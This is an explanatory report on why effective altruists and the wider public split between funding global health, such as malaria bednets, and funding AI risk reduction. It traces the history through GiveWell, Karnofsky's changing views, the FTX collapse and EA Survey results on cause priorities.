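# Future People, Dire Poverty and AI Risk: Why Effective Altruists and the Public Divide

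## Caring about future people and worrying about AI are separate claims

Effective altruism is a movement and a body of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources. Scholars at Oxford University first formalised the idea, and *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, reports that tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply it. They disagree about where the money should go. Some give first to global health and development, which aims to save and improve the lives of very poor people alive today. Others give first to reducing AI risk, the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, and often defend that choice by pointing to the huge number of people who may live in the future. Some donors who choose global health may care less about future generations, but their choice of cause is poor evidence that they do.

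A hypothetical donor, Ruth, gives $5,500 a year to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys insecticide-treated bednets for families in malarial countries. By the average figure in *Effective altruism in depth*, that is about enough to save one child's life. Ruth also thinks that a child born in 2300 will matter as much as a child alive now. She gives nothing to AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe.

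Ruth is consistent. Getting from her view of the child in 2300 to a donation for AI safety takes four claims, and she has granted only the one at the top of this list:

1. People who will live in the future matter as much as people alive now.
2. The effects of our choices on those future people outweigh everything else.
3. Advanced AI poses a serious risk to them.
4. Money that a donor gives now reduces that risk, and by enough to beat the other uses of the money.

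Ruth can believe that each future person counts fully and still doubt that effects on all of them together should decide where her money goes. She may think that nobody today can control the course of the far future, or that a dying child has a claim on her that no calculation about distant centuries can override. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism goes further and claims that far-future effects matter most of all, which many people who care about their descendants would not accept.

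She might accept even that and still doubt that AI is the danger. A donor who puts the far future above everything else, but expects people to keep control of AI, could instead fund work to reduce the risk from pandemics or nuclear weapons.

People who worry about AI can still doubt that they should donate to AI safety. In *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a biologist in their thirties says they follow AI closely and find its speed startling, but have "neither the technical skills nor the policy conviction" to do anything about AI safety. The biologist reasons that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) comes soon and goes horribly, they will not be around to help anyone in 2040, and that if it goes wonderfully, people will need the help less. For both reasons, the biologist leans toward giving to global health now.

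Jeff Kaufman draws the opposite conclusion from the same speed. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), he argues that now is a key time to push AI towards a good outcome, and that money spent today can also prepare organisations to use the larger sums he expects from people who made money in the AI boom. He and the biologist disagree about how much a donor can do. A lack of technical skill seems a better reason not to work on AI safety than not to fund people who have that skill. But a donor who cannot tell which policies would help will struggle to tell which groups to fund.

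Rejecting any one of the claims about outweighing, AI or money is enough to reject the argument that starts from future people, but it does not show that AI safety is a bad use of money. Someone might fund AI safety purely for the sake of people alive today.

### What effective altruism commits a donor to

Ruth could stop where she does and still be a committed effective altruist. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, led the drafting of the closest thing it has to an official definition. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) describes two projects: working out how to do the most good with given resources, and using the findings to try to improve the world. MacAskill deliberately left out obligations, so the definition has no rule about how much a person must give. Of the movement's leaders surveyed in 2015, 80 per cent wanted it that way.

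"Good" in this definition provisionally means wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally. MacAskill makes the equality precise by comparing two worlds, A and B, that contain the same finite set of people. The worlds are equally good if each person in A can be paired with a person in B who has the same level of wellbeing, regardless of who has which level. Ruth's belief about the child in 2300 is consistent with this principle.

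But the condition covers only worlds with the same people. It leaves open whether a world with more happy people is better than one with fewer, and human extinction would change, among other things, how many people ever exist. Ruth can therefore fully accept impartiality and remain undecided on whether the lives that never begin would make extinction any worse than the deaths alone would. Much of the argument for putting the far future first depends on this question, which the movement's definition does not settle.

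Effective altruists usually allot money and careers by cause area, meaning a broad problem treated as a single block. In an AFP report that The Standard carried in autumn 2026, Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami and a proponent of the movement, named its three big causes as global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. He called the last, which includes AI and pandemics, the most controversial. In surveys, effective altruists place both global health and AI risk near the top.

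### What the money buys

A charity evaluator's "cost of saving a life" is much higher than the price of a net. GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and directs donations to the ones it finds most cost-effective, explains the gap with a grant for nets in Guinea. According to GiveWell (2021), $4,500 bought and delivered about 1,001 nets, and people used about 795 of them. Each net in use covered 1.8 people on average, so the nets protected 1,431 people. Without the nets, about 12 of those people would have died in a year from any cause, and the nets cut that to about 11.4. Over the 2.1 years that the nets gave protection, they prevented 1.3 deaths. GiveWell then lowered this figure to one life saved because other funders might move their money elsewhere in response to the grant.

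So the figure is an estimate of the difference a donation makes, after a sometimes large correction for what would have happened anyway. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes its biggest grant to date, $276 million for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which it expects to avert 67,000 deaths. Simple division gives about $4,100 per death averted. But GiveWell credits the grant with only about 46 million additional nets, mainly because the Global Fund, a large international funder of malaria programmes, would otherwise have paid for some itself. The middle half of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times its benchmark, nearly a factor of four, and the low end is slightly below the 6 times that it requires of a grant. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but much of the chain from donation to deaths averted can still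 be checked, because surveyors can visit homes and count the nets, and researchers can compare death rates before and after a campaign.

AI safety has no equivalent figure. People who work on it worry about much larger harms than faulty chatbots or lost jobs. *Effective altruism in depth* says AI systems will more likely than not match or exceed human beings at every task this century. If people handle the change badly, a tiny elite could gain extreme power. At worst, humanity could lose control of these systems and have as little say over its future as chimpanzees have over theirs. That would be an existential catastrophe. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In this report, AI risk covers catastrophes from advanced AI, whether or not they are existential.

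Donors who want to reduce the risk pay for research centres, policy work and studies of alignment, the problem of making AI systems further human values even when they are more capable than people. An existential catastrophe can happen at most once, so nobody can count the catastrophes averted by comparing places that received funding with places that did not. The work can still be worthwhile, but these donors have to rely on argument and judgement where Ruth can consult a mortality survey.

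### How effective altruists compare causes

To compare problems as different as these, effective altruists look for ones that are large in scale, tractable and neglected. Scale is how much good solving the problem would do, tractability is how far extra resources go towards solving it, and neglectedness is how few resources it already receives. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses the same test to give career advice, but calls tractability "solvability" and adds personal fit.

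The terms can be made exact enough to multiply. In *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, solvability becomes the percentage of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve. For a problem where progress is easy, doubling might remove 10 to 100 per cent of the damage; where progress is slow, perhaps 1 per cent. The whole test then reads:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra dollar)

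The terms on the right are scale, solvability and neglectedness, and the intermediate units cancel. The neglectedness term is larger for problems that receive less money, because an extra $1 million is a 10 per cent increase for a problem that receives $10 million a year but only 0.1 per cent for one that receives $1 billion.

There is a case for both causes. More than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries, most of them from preventable causes, according to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), and GiveWell expects the programmes it funded that year to save about 86,000 lives. The scale of AI risk could be far greater if it includes everyone who might ever live. *Effective altruism in depth* counts only a few thousand researchers working on alignment, compared with hundreds of thousands or more working to make AI more powerful. Solvability is the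 hardest part of the AI case to assess, and the claim about money depends on it.

The formula is less rigorous in practice than it looks. According to *Effective Altruism*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, very few people try to solve the equation, because they usually can't get numbers for tractability and neglectedness. *Against neglectedness* argues that the framework gives neglectedness too much weight. Malaria gives this some support, because a problem can look well funded as a whole and still offer donors very good opportunities. Malaria already has a major international funder, but GiveWell estimates that without its 2026 grant, roughly 16 of the Congo's 26 provinces would have gone without a mass net campaign between 2027 and 2029.

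The other tool is expected value, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, illustrates it in *Expected value* with a scratch-off lottery ticket. The ticket has an 80 per cent chance of being worth nothing, a 15 per cent chance of $1, a 4.9999 per cent chance of $10 and a 0.0001 per cent chance of $100,000. Its expected value is $0 + $0.15 + $0.50 + $0.10, or about 75 cents, of which the one-in-a-million prize contributes 10 cents.

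This complicates Ruth's position. If she flatly rejects one of the claims, she can stop there. But if she only doubts it, then by expected-value reasoning she should discount the benefit in proportion to her doubt, and with enough people in the future, the result may still be large. It is less clear that she should act on that result. 80,000 Hours' *Expected value* recommends seeking the highest expected value as a theoretical ideal but warns against always calculating it explicitly, because errors in the model and missing factors can make an estimate far too optimistic. That warning applies more strongly to a guess about AI and the year 2300 than to an estimate of the benefit of a net in Guinea.

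### "Longtermist" and "neartermist" are labels for groups of causes

Effective altruists often call AI safety a "longtermist" cause and global health a "neartermist" one. In practice, these words usually name groups of causes, which don't always match the values the words seem to describe. In *Longtermist causes is a tricky classification*, Lizka distinguishes projects meant to influence the long-term future from a cluster of work, including AI safety and pandemic prevention, that got the label partly for historical reasons. Developing better flu vaccines is close to this cluster, although many who do it want to protect people alive today. Research into the moral standing of non-human beings can be motivated entirely by concern for the long-term future and still fall outside the cluster.

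Lizka invents several people to show the misreadings that result. Ariel works on AI safety, so everyone assumes she fully endorses longtermism. Gascon works on it too, but only because he finds the project interesting or sees AI as a near-term harm. Lizka also quotes an interview with a real person, Karnofsky, who gives only a minority of his moral weight to the argument from the sheer number of future people. He works on AI because he considers the risks "imminent and real enough" to compete with other causes even on a much lower valuation of the future.

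The label also misleads in the other direction. The longtermist cluster tends to attract people willing to work on unlikely events and wait a long time for feedback, traits that have little to do with how someone values the future. A donor who wants results she can check, or who dislikes long odds, may choose global health for that reason alone. Ruth would count as a neartermist on most tallies, though she gives no preference to people who live near her in time.

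Several questions remain. How did bed nets and AI safety become rival causes within a single movement? Which of the four claims do effective altruists and the wider public accept? Does a donor who values future people have good reason to put the global poor first, and can the argument for putting the far future first meet the objections to it? How serious is the danger from AI, and how strong is the case for reducing it if we count only people alive today? Since the two groups of donors share budgets, funders and some projects, how far do they need to agree?

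## How global health and AI risk became separate causes

The people who built effective altruism's poverty charities and the people who first worried about AI came from different circles. The two groups met in the late 2000s and began to share the name "effective altruism" around 2013. By then they were already arguing about AI, and the argument had little to do with whether future people matter.

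### Separate beginnings

The poverty side goes back to "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", a 1972 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer that responded to the refugee crisis in East Bengal. Singer argued that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, and that distance makes no difference. He reasoned that someone who would ruin their clothes to pull a drowning child out of a pond should also be willing to pay to save a child in another country.

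The argument depends on there being a charity that actually saves children's lives, and in 2007 Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell to look for one. Two years later, MacAskill and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income. At first, the pledge covered only charities that fight poverty in developing countries.

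Concern about AI came out of speculation about technology and philosophical work on the far future. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It came to focus on "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals are compatible with what humans want. In 2002 and 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk and argued that anyone trying to maximise total wellbeing should make reducing it their first priority. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Nick Beckstead developed a general case for putting the far future first.

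Karnofsky met people from this second circle in the year he started GiveWell. He calls them "pre-effective-altruists" in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he wrote in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell. He uses that name because the term "effective altruist" did not yet exist and altruism was not clearly their main interest. The blogs he associated with them, Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong, were mostly about how to reason well. In 2010, Less Wrong held a contest for the best article on efficient charity, and the two circles began to overlap.

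### An argument in the comments, 2010

In GiveWell's short blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky said that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think the Singularity Institute was a good place for a donor's money. A reader asked whether any charity for people alive today could compete with even a small reduction in existential risk. Karnofsky replied that he "definitely" valued future generations, and that a project which cut the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1 per cent would deserve a lot of investment, but he had not found one he believed would do anything like that. It also bothered him that the arguments for existential risk charities would sound equally good almost regardless of the facts about the world, who ran the charity or what they planned to do.

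Beckstead disagreed. He pointed out that in some swing states one vote has roughly a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding a US presidential election, and nobody thinks this alone makes voting irrational. So it could also be reasonable to pay for a 1-in-10-million chance of cutting existential risk by 1 per cent. That is an expected reduction of one in a billion, which Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly achieve.

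With about 7 billion people then alive, reducing the risk by one in a billion would save seven lives in expectation. At today's price, Ruth's donations to the Against Malaria Foundation would save that many in about seven years. Beckstead claimed only that the bet was not absurd, and conceded that other uses of the money might do more good. To do more good than bednets, donations to reduce the risk would have to lower it by more than one in a billion, or the calculation would have to include people not yet born.

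Karnofsky answered that he had no objection to low probabilities themselves, and would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he were confident in the figure. He objected to the reasoning in what Yudkowsky had named "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger tells an absurd story with stakes so vast that even a tiny chance of its being true seems to justify handing over your money. Karnofsky felt unable to say that the institute's chance of success was above any threshold. Beckstead thought people could usually name a minimum probability, such as one in a million, even when they could not give an exact estimate.

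In terms of Ruth's list, Karnofsky had accepted the claim about future people and was stuck on the claim about money.

### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

Donors kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the institute. For years GiveWell could answer that AI was outside its scope, but in 2011 it announced GiveWell Labs, which would consider any kind of giving opportunity. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, explained why he still would not recommend the institute. He had three objections to its argument:

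- **Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous.** Suppose the institute built an AI far more capable than people, with goals that it believed it had proved safe, and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the proof. Karnofsky still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. Complex plans usually fail, he thought, when nobody can test them along the way.
- **The institute overlooked a safer kind of AI.** Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called software like this a "tool". An "agent" would also work out which action best served its aim, but would then carry it out. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, and feared that the institute was encouraging people to build agents.
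- **Its scenario was too specific.** More limited AI might change the world so much that any theory written beforehand would be useless. In an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, which GiveWell (2011) published, Karnofsky had compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use.

He was just as critical of the organisation, which he said had few impressive endorsements, seldom set measurable goals, and seemed convinced of its own superior rationality without the achievements to match. It lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He also rejected the common argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, and noted that the institute's most prominent figures rejected it too.

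Karnofsky called the reduction of existential risks "a relatively high-potential cause" and put it on the agenda of GiveWell Labs, so his post was not an attack on such work in general. He suggested that donors who cared about the cause should set money aside for better organisations in future.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the institute's new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, agreed with much of what Karnofsky said about its past competence. When Muehlhauser first phoned the institute's advisers, most told him the institute had never asked for their advice.

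Yudkowsky did not accept the tool argument. He thought tools might be somewhat safer, but that the underlying mathematics would be nearly as hard to get right. In the same discussion, a system administrator said that when one of his programs answers a question reliably, he lets it act on the answer, because he wants to deal with it as little as possible. This would be a problem for Karnofsky's argument even if safe tools were possible, since people would have a constant incentive to turn them into agents.

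### Why he changed his mind

Four years later, Karnofsky made AI a funding priority. He announced the decision in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In September, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarised what had changed, and a longer document that Open Philanthropy published alongside it gave his reasons.

The most important one was about experts. In 2012, he had assumed that a topic this important must have a community of experts, and that their silence meant they had strong counterarguments. Then he moved to San Francisco and got to know people who worked in AI. Most of their colleagues had no such counterarguments. They were uninterested in the subject, or reluctant to discuss it for fear of looking unserious.

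Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) was a clearer test. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication, thought its message very similar to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. But it drew a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that aligning AI with human values was a real problem. Karnofsky thought the criticisms he read were weak, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. No established field was responsible for the question, and after a conference on it in early 2015, he concluded that nobody had been holding back a decisive objection.

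The technology had changed as well. Karnofsky came to think that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error how to earn the most reward, might make agents easier to build than tools. He had also been counting on people being able to see how a system reached its answers, and deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, made that very hard.

Finally, Karnofsky became less insistent on feedback loops, meaning repeatedly trying something, seeing how it goes and adjusting it. GiveWell was his attempt to give charities better feedback loops. But when his team looked through 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, many had received little of this feedback and had followed their founders' original vision fairly closely. He was also impressed by how many of Jeremy Bentham's moral conclusions, reached largely by argument, now look ahead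 of their time. This argument from past successes is the weakest part of his account, because a list of successes cannot show how many similar projects failed. Karnofsky considered the possibility that only the lucky projects had been remembered, but doubted that it explained everything.

Karnofsky also acknowledged that his social circle had changed. He and Beckstead were now housemates, and Beckstead worked at Open Philanthropy. He thought this was a relatively minor influence, though that judgment is hard for him or anyone else to check.

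He already valued future people in 2010, when he turned the institute down, and he does not report changing his mind about them. He also did not turn against global health. He rejected the idea that donating to GiveWell's top charities "can't be rational if you care about future generations", and thought that preferring those charities to speculative work was highly defensible for people with little time to investigate.

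Karnofsky's case for the new priority was fairly cautious. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he put the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. By this he meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He expected most of the effects to be good, but thought that misuse or an accident could cause a global catastrophe, and that very few people were working to prevent one. His biggest reservation had long been whether anyone could do useful work so far ahead. He now believed some technical problems were already worth studying, though he accepted that the effort could easily be futile. In the first year, he was committing senior staff time more than money.

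### Dylan Matthews objects

Like Karnofsky, the journalist Dylan Matthews was an outsider who found the movement's interest in AI strange. He had written admiringly about people who took highly paid jobs so they could give to global health charities. In 2015, he went to the movement's main conference, EA Global, and found that most people he met wanted to talk about AI.

He then wrote an article for Vox that accused the AI camp of relying on Pascal's Mugging. He argued that the camp could justify its work only by telling a tiny chance of success from one many orders of magnitude smaller, and that nobody can do this. He also suspected that more AI research might bring the feared disaster closer, and thought it rather convenient that computer scientists had persuaded one another that the best way to save the world was computer science research.

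Defenders of the work replied that MIRI had disowned the Mugging argument years before. They thought the chance of doing useful work was far higher than Matthews implied, and compared it to the chance that a campaign volunteer swings an election. They added that lobbying politicians and forecasting technology don't make AI more powerful. In response to the charge of self-interest, they said critics dismissed people in the field as uninformed if they weren't computer scientists and as self-serving if they were.

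The defenders were more convincing about tiny probabilities. Matthews had given reasons to be uncertain about AI, but uncertainty doesn't justify an estimate near one in a quadrillion. However, Matthews also wrote about the movement's culture, including how some people working on existential risk treated people working on poverty, and the reply mostly didn't address this.

Eleven years later, Matthews retracted his criticism of the AI work in *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026). He says he was wrong to dismiss AI and had put too much trust in mainstream institutions' silence about it. Karnofsky had blamed the same misplaced trust for his own mistake. Matthews now works for Open Philanthropy under its new name, which may bias him. But his evidence is mainly about the progress of AI, which readers can judge for themselves.

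He concedes less than the title might suggest. He accepts that it was right to take the technology seriously, which supports the claim about AI on Ruth's list much more than the claim about money. One commenter objected that AI companies would have done much of the safety research anyway to make their products reliable. Another suggested that early safety advocates may have made the race to build AI start sooner by introducing founders to one another and encouraging the creation of OpenAI.

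### Organisations draw a line

GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and separated from GiveWell in 2017. GiveWell kept looking for outstanding global health charities. Open Philanthropy took on AI, along with pandemics, farm animals and several areas of US policy, and continued to fund charities on GiveWell's advice. Most of its money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

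In the same year, the Centre for Effective Altruism launched four donor funds, one each for global health and development, animal welfare, the long-term future and building the movement. Donors could split a gift among them but had to decide how much each cause would get. Also around 2017, MacAskill and Ord coined the word "longtermism", which soon became a group name for AI safety and pandemic prevention.

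By 2018 the balance between causes had become so sensitive that critics counted the pages in the new edition of the centre's *Effective Altruism Handbook*. AI took up 45.7 per cent of the sections on causes, according to figures quoted in *Proposal*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That count left out the articles on global poverty and animals, which spent more than half their length on reasons why a reader might not choose those causes. Page counts are a crude measure, and a new subject needs more explaining than malaria does, but it is harder to excuse an introduction to global poverty that gives most of its space to doubts about choosing that cause. The centre later revised the handbook, although *Proposal* calls the changes minor.

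### Different work, different people

Practical differences would have separated the causes even without disputes about page counts. Someone who is good at checking a bed net campaign may be bad at judging whether AI research is promising. An evaluator who applied GiveWell's usual standard of evidence to AI safety would also fund almost none of it.

The causes also recruit differently. *Proposal* argues that AI safety needs a small number of exceptional researchers, since someone slightly less able might accidentally help to make AI more powerful. Poverty charities can use many more people and survive ordinary mistakes. This is probably too generous to poverty work, because Karnofsky expected many charities with difficult programmes and little measurement to disappoint. Still, career advice aimed at a few brilliant programmers is little use to someone who wants to manage a vaccination campaign.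 One commenter observed that conferences, similarly, help someone choosing an AI research agenda more than someone who simply wants to give 10 per cent of their income to GiveWell's top charity.

The two causes also raise money differently. Most people already want to help the very poor, so a small nudge may be enough to move their donation to a better charity. The case for AI safety seemed odd to most donors, and its fundraisers spent a long time with a few very rich people. According to *Proposal*, the movement therefore neglected ordinary donors who would gladly have given to global health.

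*Proposal* concludes that longtermism should leave and form its own organisation. Several commenters thought this would hurt the poverty side, because longtermists ran much of the forum, the conferences and the funds. Others replied that one or two people could keep the forum going. A commenter who worked on AI safety said he was "fundamentally an EA" and only "contingently a longtermist", since his choice of cause depended on what he thought would work. If he believed he couldn't influence the distant future, he would probably work on animal welfare, and if he saw no good opportunities there, on helping people alive now.

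### The publicity of 2022 and the collapse of FTX

Until 2022, effective altruists argued about this mostly among themselves. That year, MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a defence of longtermism for general readers, and newspapers and magazines covered it widely. A political action committee backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, spent $11 million supporting an unsuccessful congressional candidate in Oregon who campaigned on preparing for pandemics. Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments by June, and he planned to give away up to $1 billion by the end of the year. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*, published that October, described longtermism as having moved from the fringes of the movement to its forefront.

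In November, FTX went bankrupt, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Charities relying on promised grants never received them, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that some faced demands to return money they had already been given. People who worked on malaria or farm animals, and had never expected money from FTX, now belonged to a movement widely known for the fraud.

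*Proposal* came out of this anger and blames the crisis entirely on longtermists. They had been the main beneficiaries of the Future Fund. But Bankman-Fried said he was "earning to give", taking a lucrative career to donate the proceeds, and Matthews had first come across that idea among supporters of global health. The fraud was a good reason to distrust very large donors and the organisations that depended on them, though it had no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

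### AI moves to the centre

In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of very advanced AI go well. It had already been moving in this direction, and for years its list of the world's most pressing problems had been almost entirely longtermist. A commenter on Matthews's post, whose first job in the movement was at Giving What We Can, had opposed the earlier turn to longtermism and worried about the new focus on AI. By 2026, the commenter thought they had "got a lot of that wrong", mainly because AI was advancing so fast.

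In November 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving and arranged its work into separate funds for areas such as global health, AI safety and animal welfare. Global health and AI safety still share an institution, but outside donors can now support one without paying for the other. The organisation invites those who want to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that the new name was meant to distinguish the organisation from Good Ventures. Transformer also quotes the organisation as saying it had raised over $300 million from other donors for global health and wellbeing in the last few years.

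GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* and Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* still open with the same description of the problem, because a single organisation began investigating it in 2014.

### Did the movement pivot?

Many critics say that effective altruism started with poverty and later shifted to AI, and *Proposal* gives the same account. Its comments also quote the opposite view from Muehlhauser, that global poverty, animal welfare, the long-term future and movement building were all major themes at the first "EA Summit" in 2013 and for at least a few years before. Muehlhauser was running MIRI at the time, so he knew what was discussed, but he was also likely to notice his own side more.

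The record supports his account of who was there early on. Karnofsky was hearing about AI risk in 2007, two years before Giving What We Can was founded, and Beckstead was defending existential risk work in GiveWell's comments in 2010. When 80,000 Hours surveyed its members around 2012, 34 per cent already intended to give to existential risk work.

Most newcomers, however, would have encountered effective altruism as a movement against poverty. Giving What We Can's pledge was originally about poverty, and so was most of MacAskill's first book for general readers, *Doing Good Better* (2015). Matthews had covered the movement for a national newspaper and knew that some of its members worried about AI, but he was still surprised by what he found at the conference. Someone who joined because of bednets and later received a handbook with a lot of material on AI had reason to feel that the movement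 had changed.

The funding figures are more mixed, and they count against the claim that the movement abandoned the poor. A spreadsheet that effective altruists passed around in 2022 put global health at about 54 per cent of the movement's funding that year, down from nearly all of it in 2012 but still the largest share. Total funding had grown so much that global health was receiving far more money than before. MIT Technology Review reports that GiveWell directed over $187 million to malaria nets and medication in 2021 alone, while Open Philanthropy had spent $260 million on AI risk in its entire history.

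"Pivot" is a fair description of 80,000 Hours and of what the movement told beginners, but not of GiveWell, which kept doing what it was founded to do and grew. Saying that only the weight given to each cause changed also understates what happened. That change came largely because a few people in charge of a great deal of money changed their minds. Karnofsky, whose decision may have mattered most, had spent years looking for reasons not to change his.

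## What surveys of effective altruists show

Karnofsky and a few other funders decided where much of the movement's money went, but they are a small part of the movement. The best evidence of what most effective altruists think comes from the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every year or two.

In the 2024 survey, effective altruists gave AI risk and global health and poverty similar ratings. About 1,850 people rated a list of causes on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority, and they could give several causes the same rating. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that around 70 per cent rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and around 70 per cent rated global health and poverty that highly. Slightly more people rated AI risk the top priority, at 35 per cent compared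 with 30 per cent for global health and poverty.

A large part of the movement thinks bednets and AI safety both deserve a lot of money, and this overlap is more informative than which of the two ranked higher. If 70 per cent of people rate each cause highly, at least 40 per cent must rate both highly. Biosecurity, which covers pandemics and biological weapons, came next at 62 per cent. Animal welfare divided people more: 21 per cent made it the top priority, but about 45 per cent placed it below the near-top causes.

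Rethink Priorities also asked people to divide the movement's resources among four groups of causes. On average, they gave 36.6 per cent to near-term causes that help people, 35.0 per cent to longtermist causes, 24.3 per cent to near-term causes that help animals, and 10.0 per cent to everything else. These averages add up to almost 106 per cent, perhaps because some people left a box blank, so the 1.6-point gap between the first two is too small to show a clear preference.

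The label on the longtermist group was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so people who worry about AI only because it might harm those alive today would probably have put their share there too.

The ranking of causes also depends on how finely a survey divides them. In *EA Survey*, Elsey and Moss describe a supplementary survey of about 600 people a year earlier, which used narrower categories. Global health received the largest share, 29.7 per cent, but AI risk (23.2 per cent) and other existential risks (16.0 per cent) together received 39.2 per cent. These respondents wanted global health to receive a smaller share than it did in 2019, but a larger one than the movement's leaders favoured that year.

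### Who answers the survey

Respondents are volunteers, and nobody has a list of all effective altruists to check the sample against. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024) invited people to complete a questionnaire of about ten minutes and offered a draw in which one respondent would win $1,000 to donate.

The sample probably over-represents the movement's most involved members. In the comments on Moss and Schmiess's *EA Survey 2020*, David Moss, who directs research at Rethink Priorities, says the survey reaches a larger proportion of them than of people with a casual interest. This affects the results because the two groups have different priorities. In 2024, highly engaged respondents allocated 38.9 per cent of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6 per cent to near-term causes that help people. Less engaged respondents allocated 29.7 per cent and 45.8 per cent.

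The averages imply that more than half of the sample was highly engaged. If highly engaged people made up only a quarter of the movement, reweighting the answers to match would give averages of about 42 per cent for near-term human causes and 32 per cent for longtermist ones. The quarter is hypothetical, but global health could easily have a clear lead among everyone who identifies with the movement, rather than the near-tie in the published averages.

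### How AI risk caught up

In 2015, global poverty was clearly the top cause. Its average rating then fell while AI risk's rose, and by 2024 the two were level. Ratings for most other causes peaked around 2020, during the pandemic and while the movement's funding was growing fast. Since 2022, only the ratings for AI risk and animal welfare have risen. Climate change and mental health had their lowest average ratings on record in 2024.

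Different people answer each year, so a rising average doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The movement could have recruited more people who already cared about AI. By 2018, new members were much more favourable to longtermist causes than new members had been in 2015, which is some sign that this happened. Books, articles and conferences may have persuaded them before they took their first survey, or they may have joined because they already agreed.

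### Does involvement change minds?

Respondents to the survey rate their own engagement on a five-point scale. The top level includes activities such as leading a local group or working at an effective altruist organisation. Rethink Priorities counts the top two levels as high engagement.

In 2022, highly engaged effective altruists favoured longtermist causes much more often than less engaged ones did. Elsey and Moss looked at which causes each person rated highest, whether or not that rating was "top priority". Overall, 38 per cent gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, 21 per cent only to neartermist ones, 26 per cent to at least one of each, and 16 per cent to neither. Among the highly engaged, 47 per cent gave it only to longtermist causes and 13 per cent only to neartermist ones. Among the less engaged, the figures were 26 and 31 per cent.

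One commenter on Elsey and Moss's report objected that the measure of engagement favours people who work inside the movement. A nurse who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities might count as less engaged than a student who runs a discussion group on AI. Moss agreed that engagement is not the same as commitment, but said other measures showed the same pattern. Even people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, which began as a promise to fight poverty, leaned more towards longtermist causes than other respondents did.

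*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a survey of about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week working on one of effective altruism's causes. They considered global health and animal welfare more promising than AI risk. About 45 per cent disagreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, and about 25 per cent agreed.

In the discussion that followed, Moss pointed to the more than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations in his own data, who put AI risk and biosecurity first. He also thought "promising" was ambiguous, since it suits a young field better than an established one. The larger sample and the question about resources make the EA Survey the better guide to priorities. But the smaller survey is a reason not to assume that everyone doing serious work in the movement wants it to centre on the far future.

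At least three things could explain why the most involved effective altruists favour work on AI risk. Involvement may persuade people, those who already agree may become more involved, or those who disagree may drift away.

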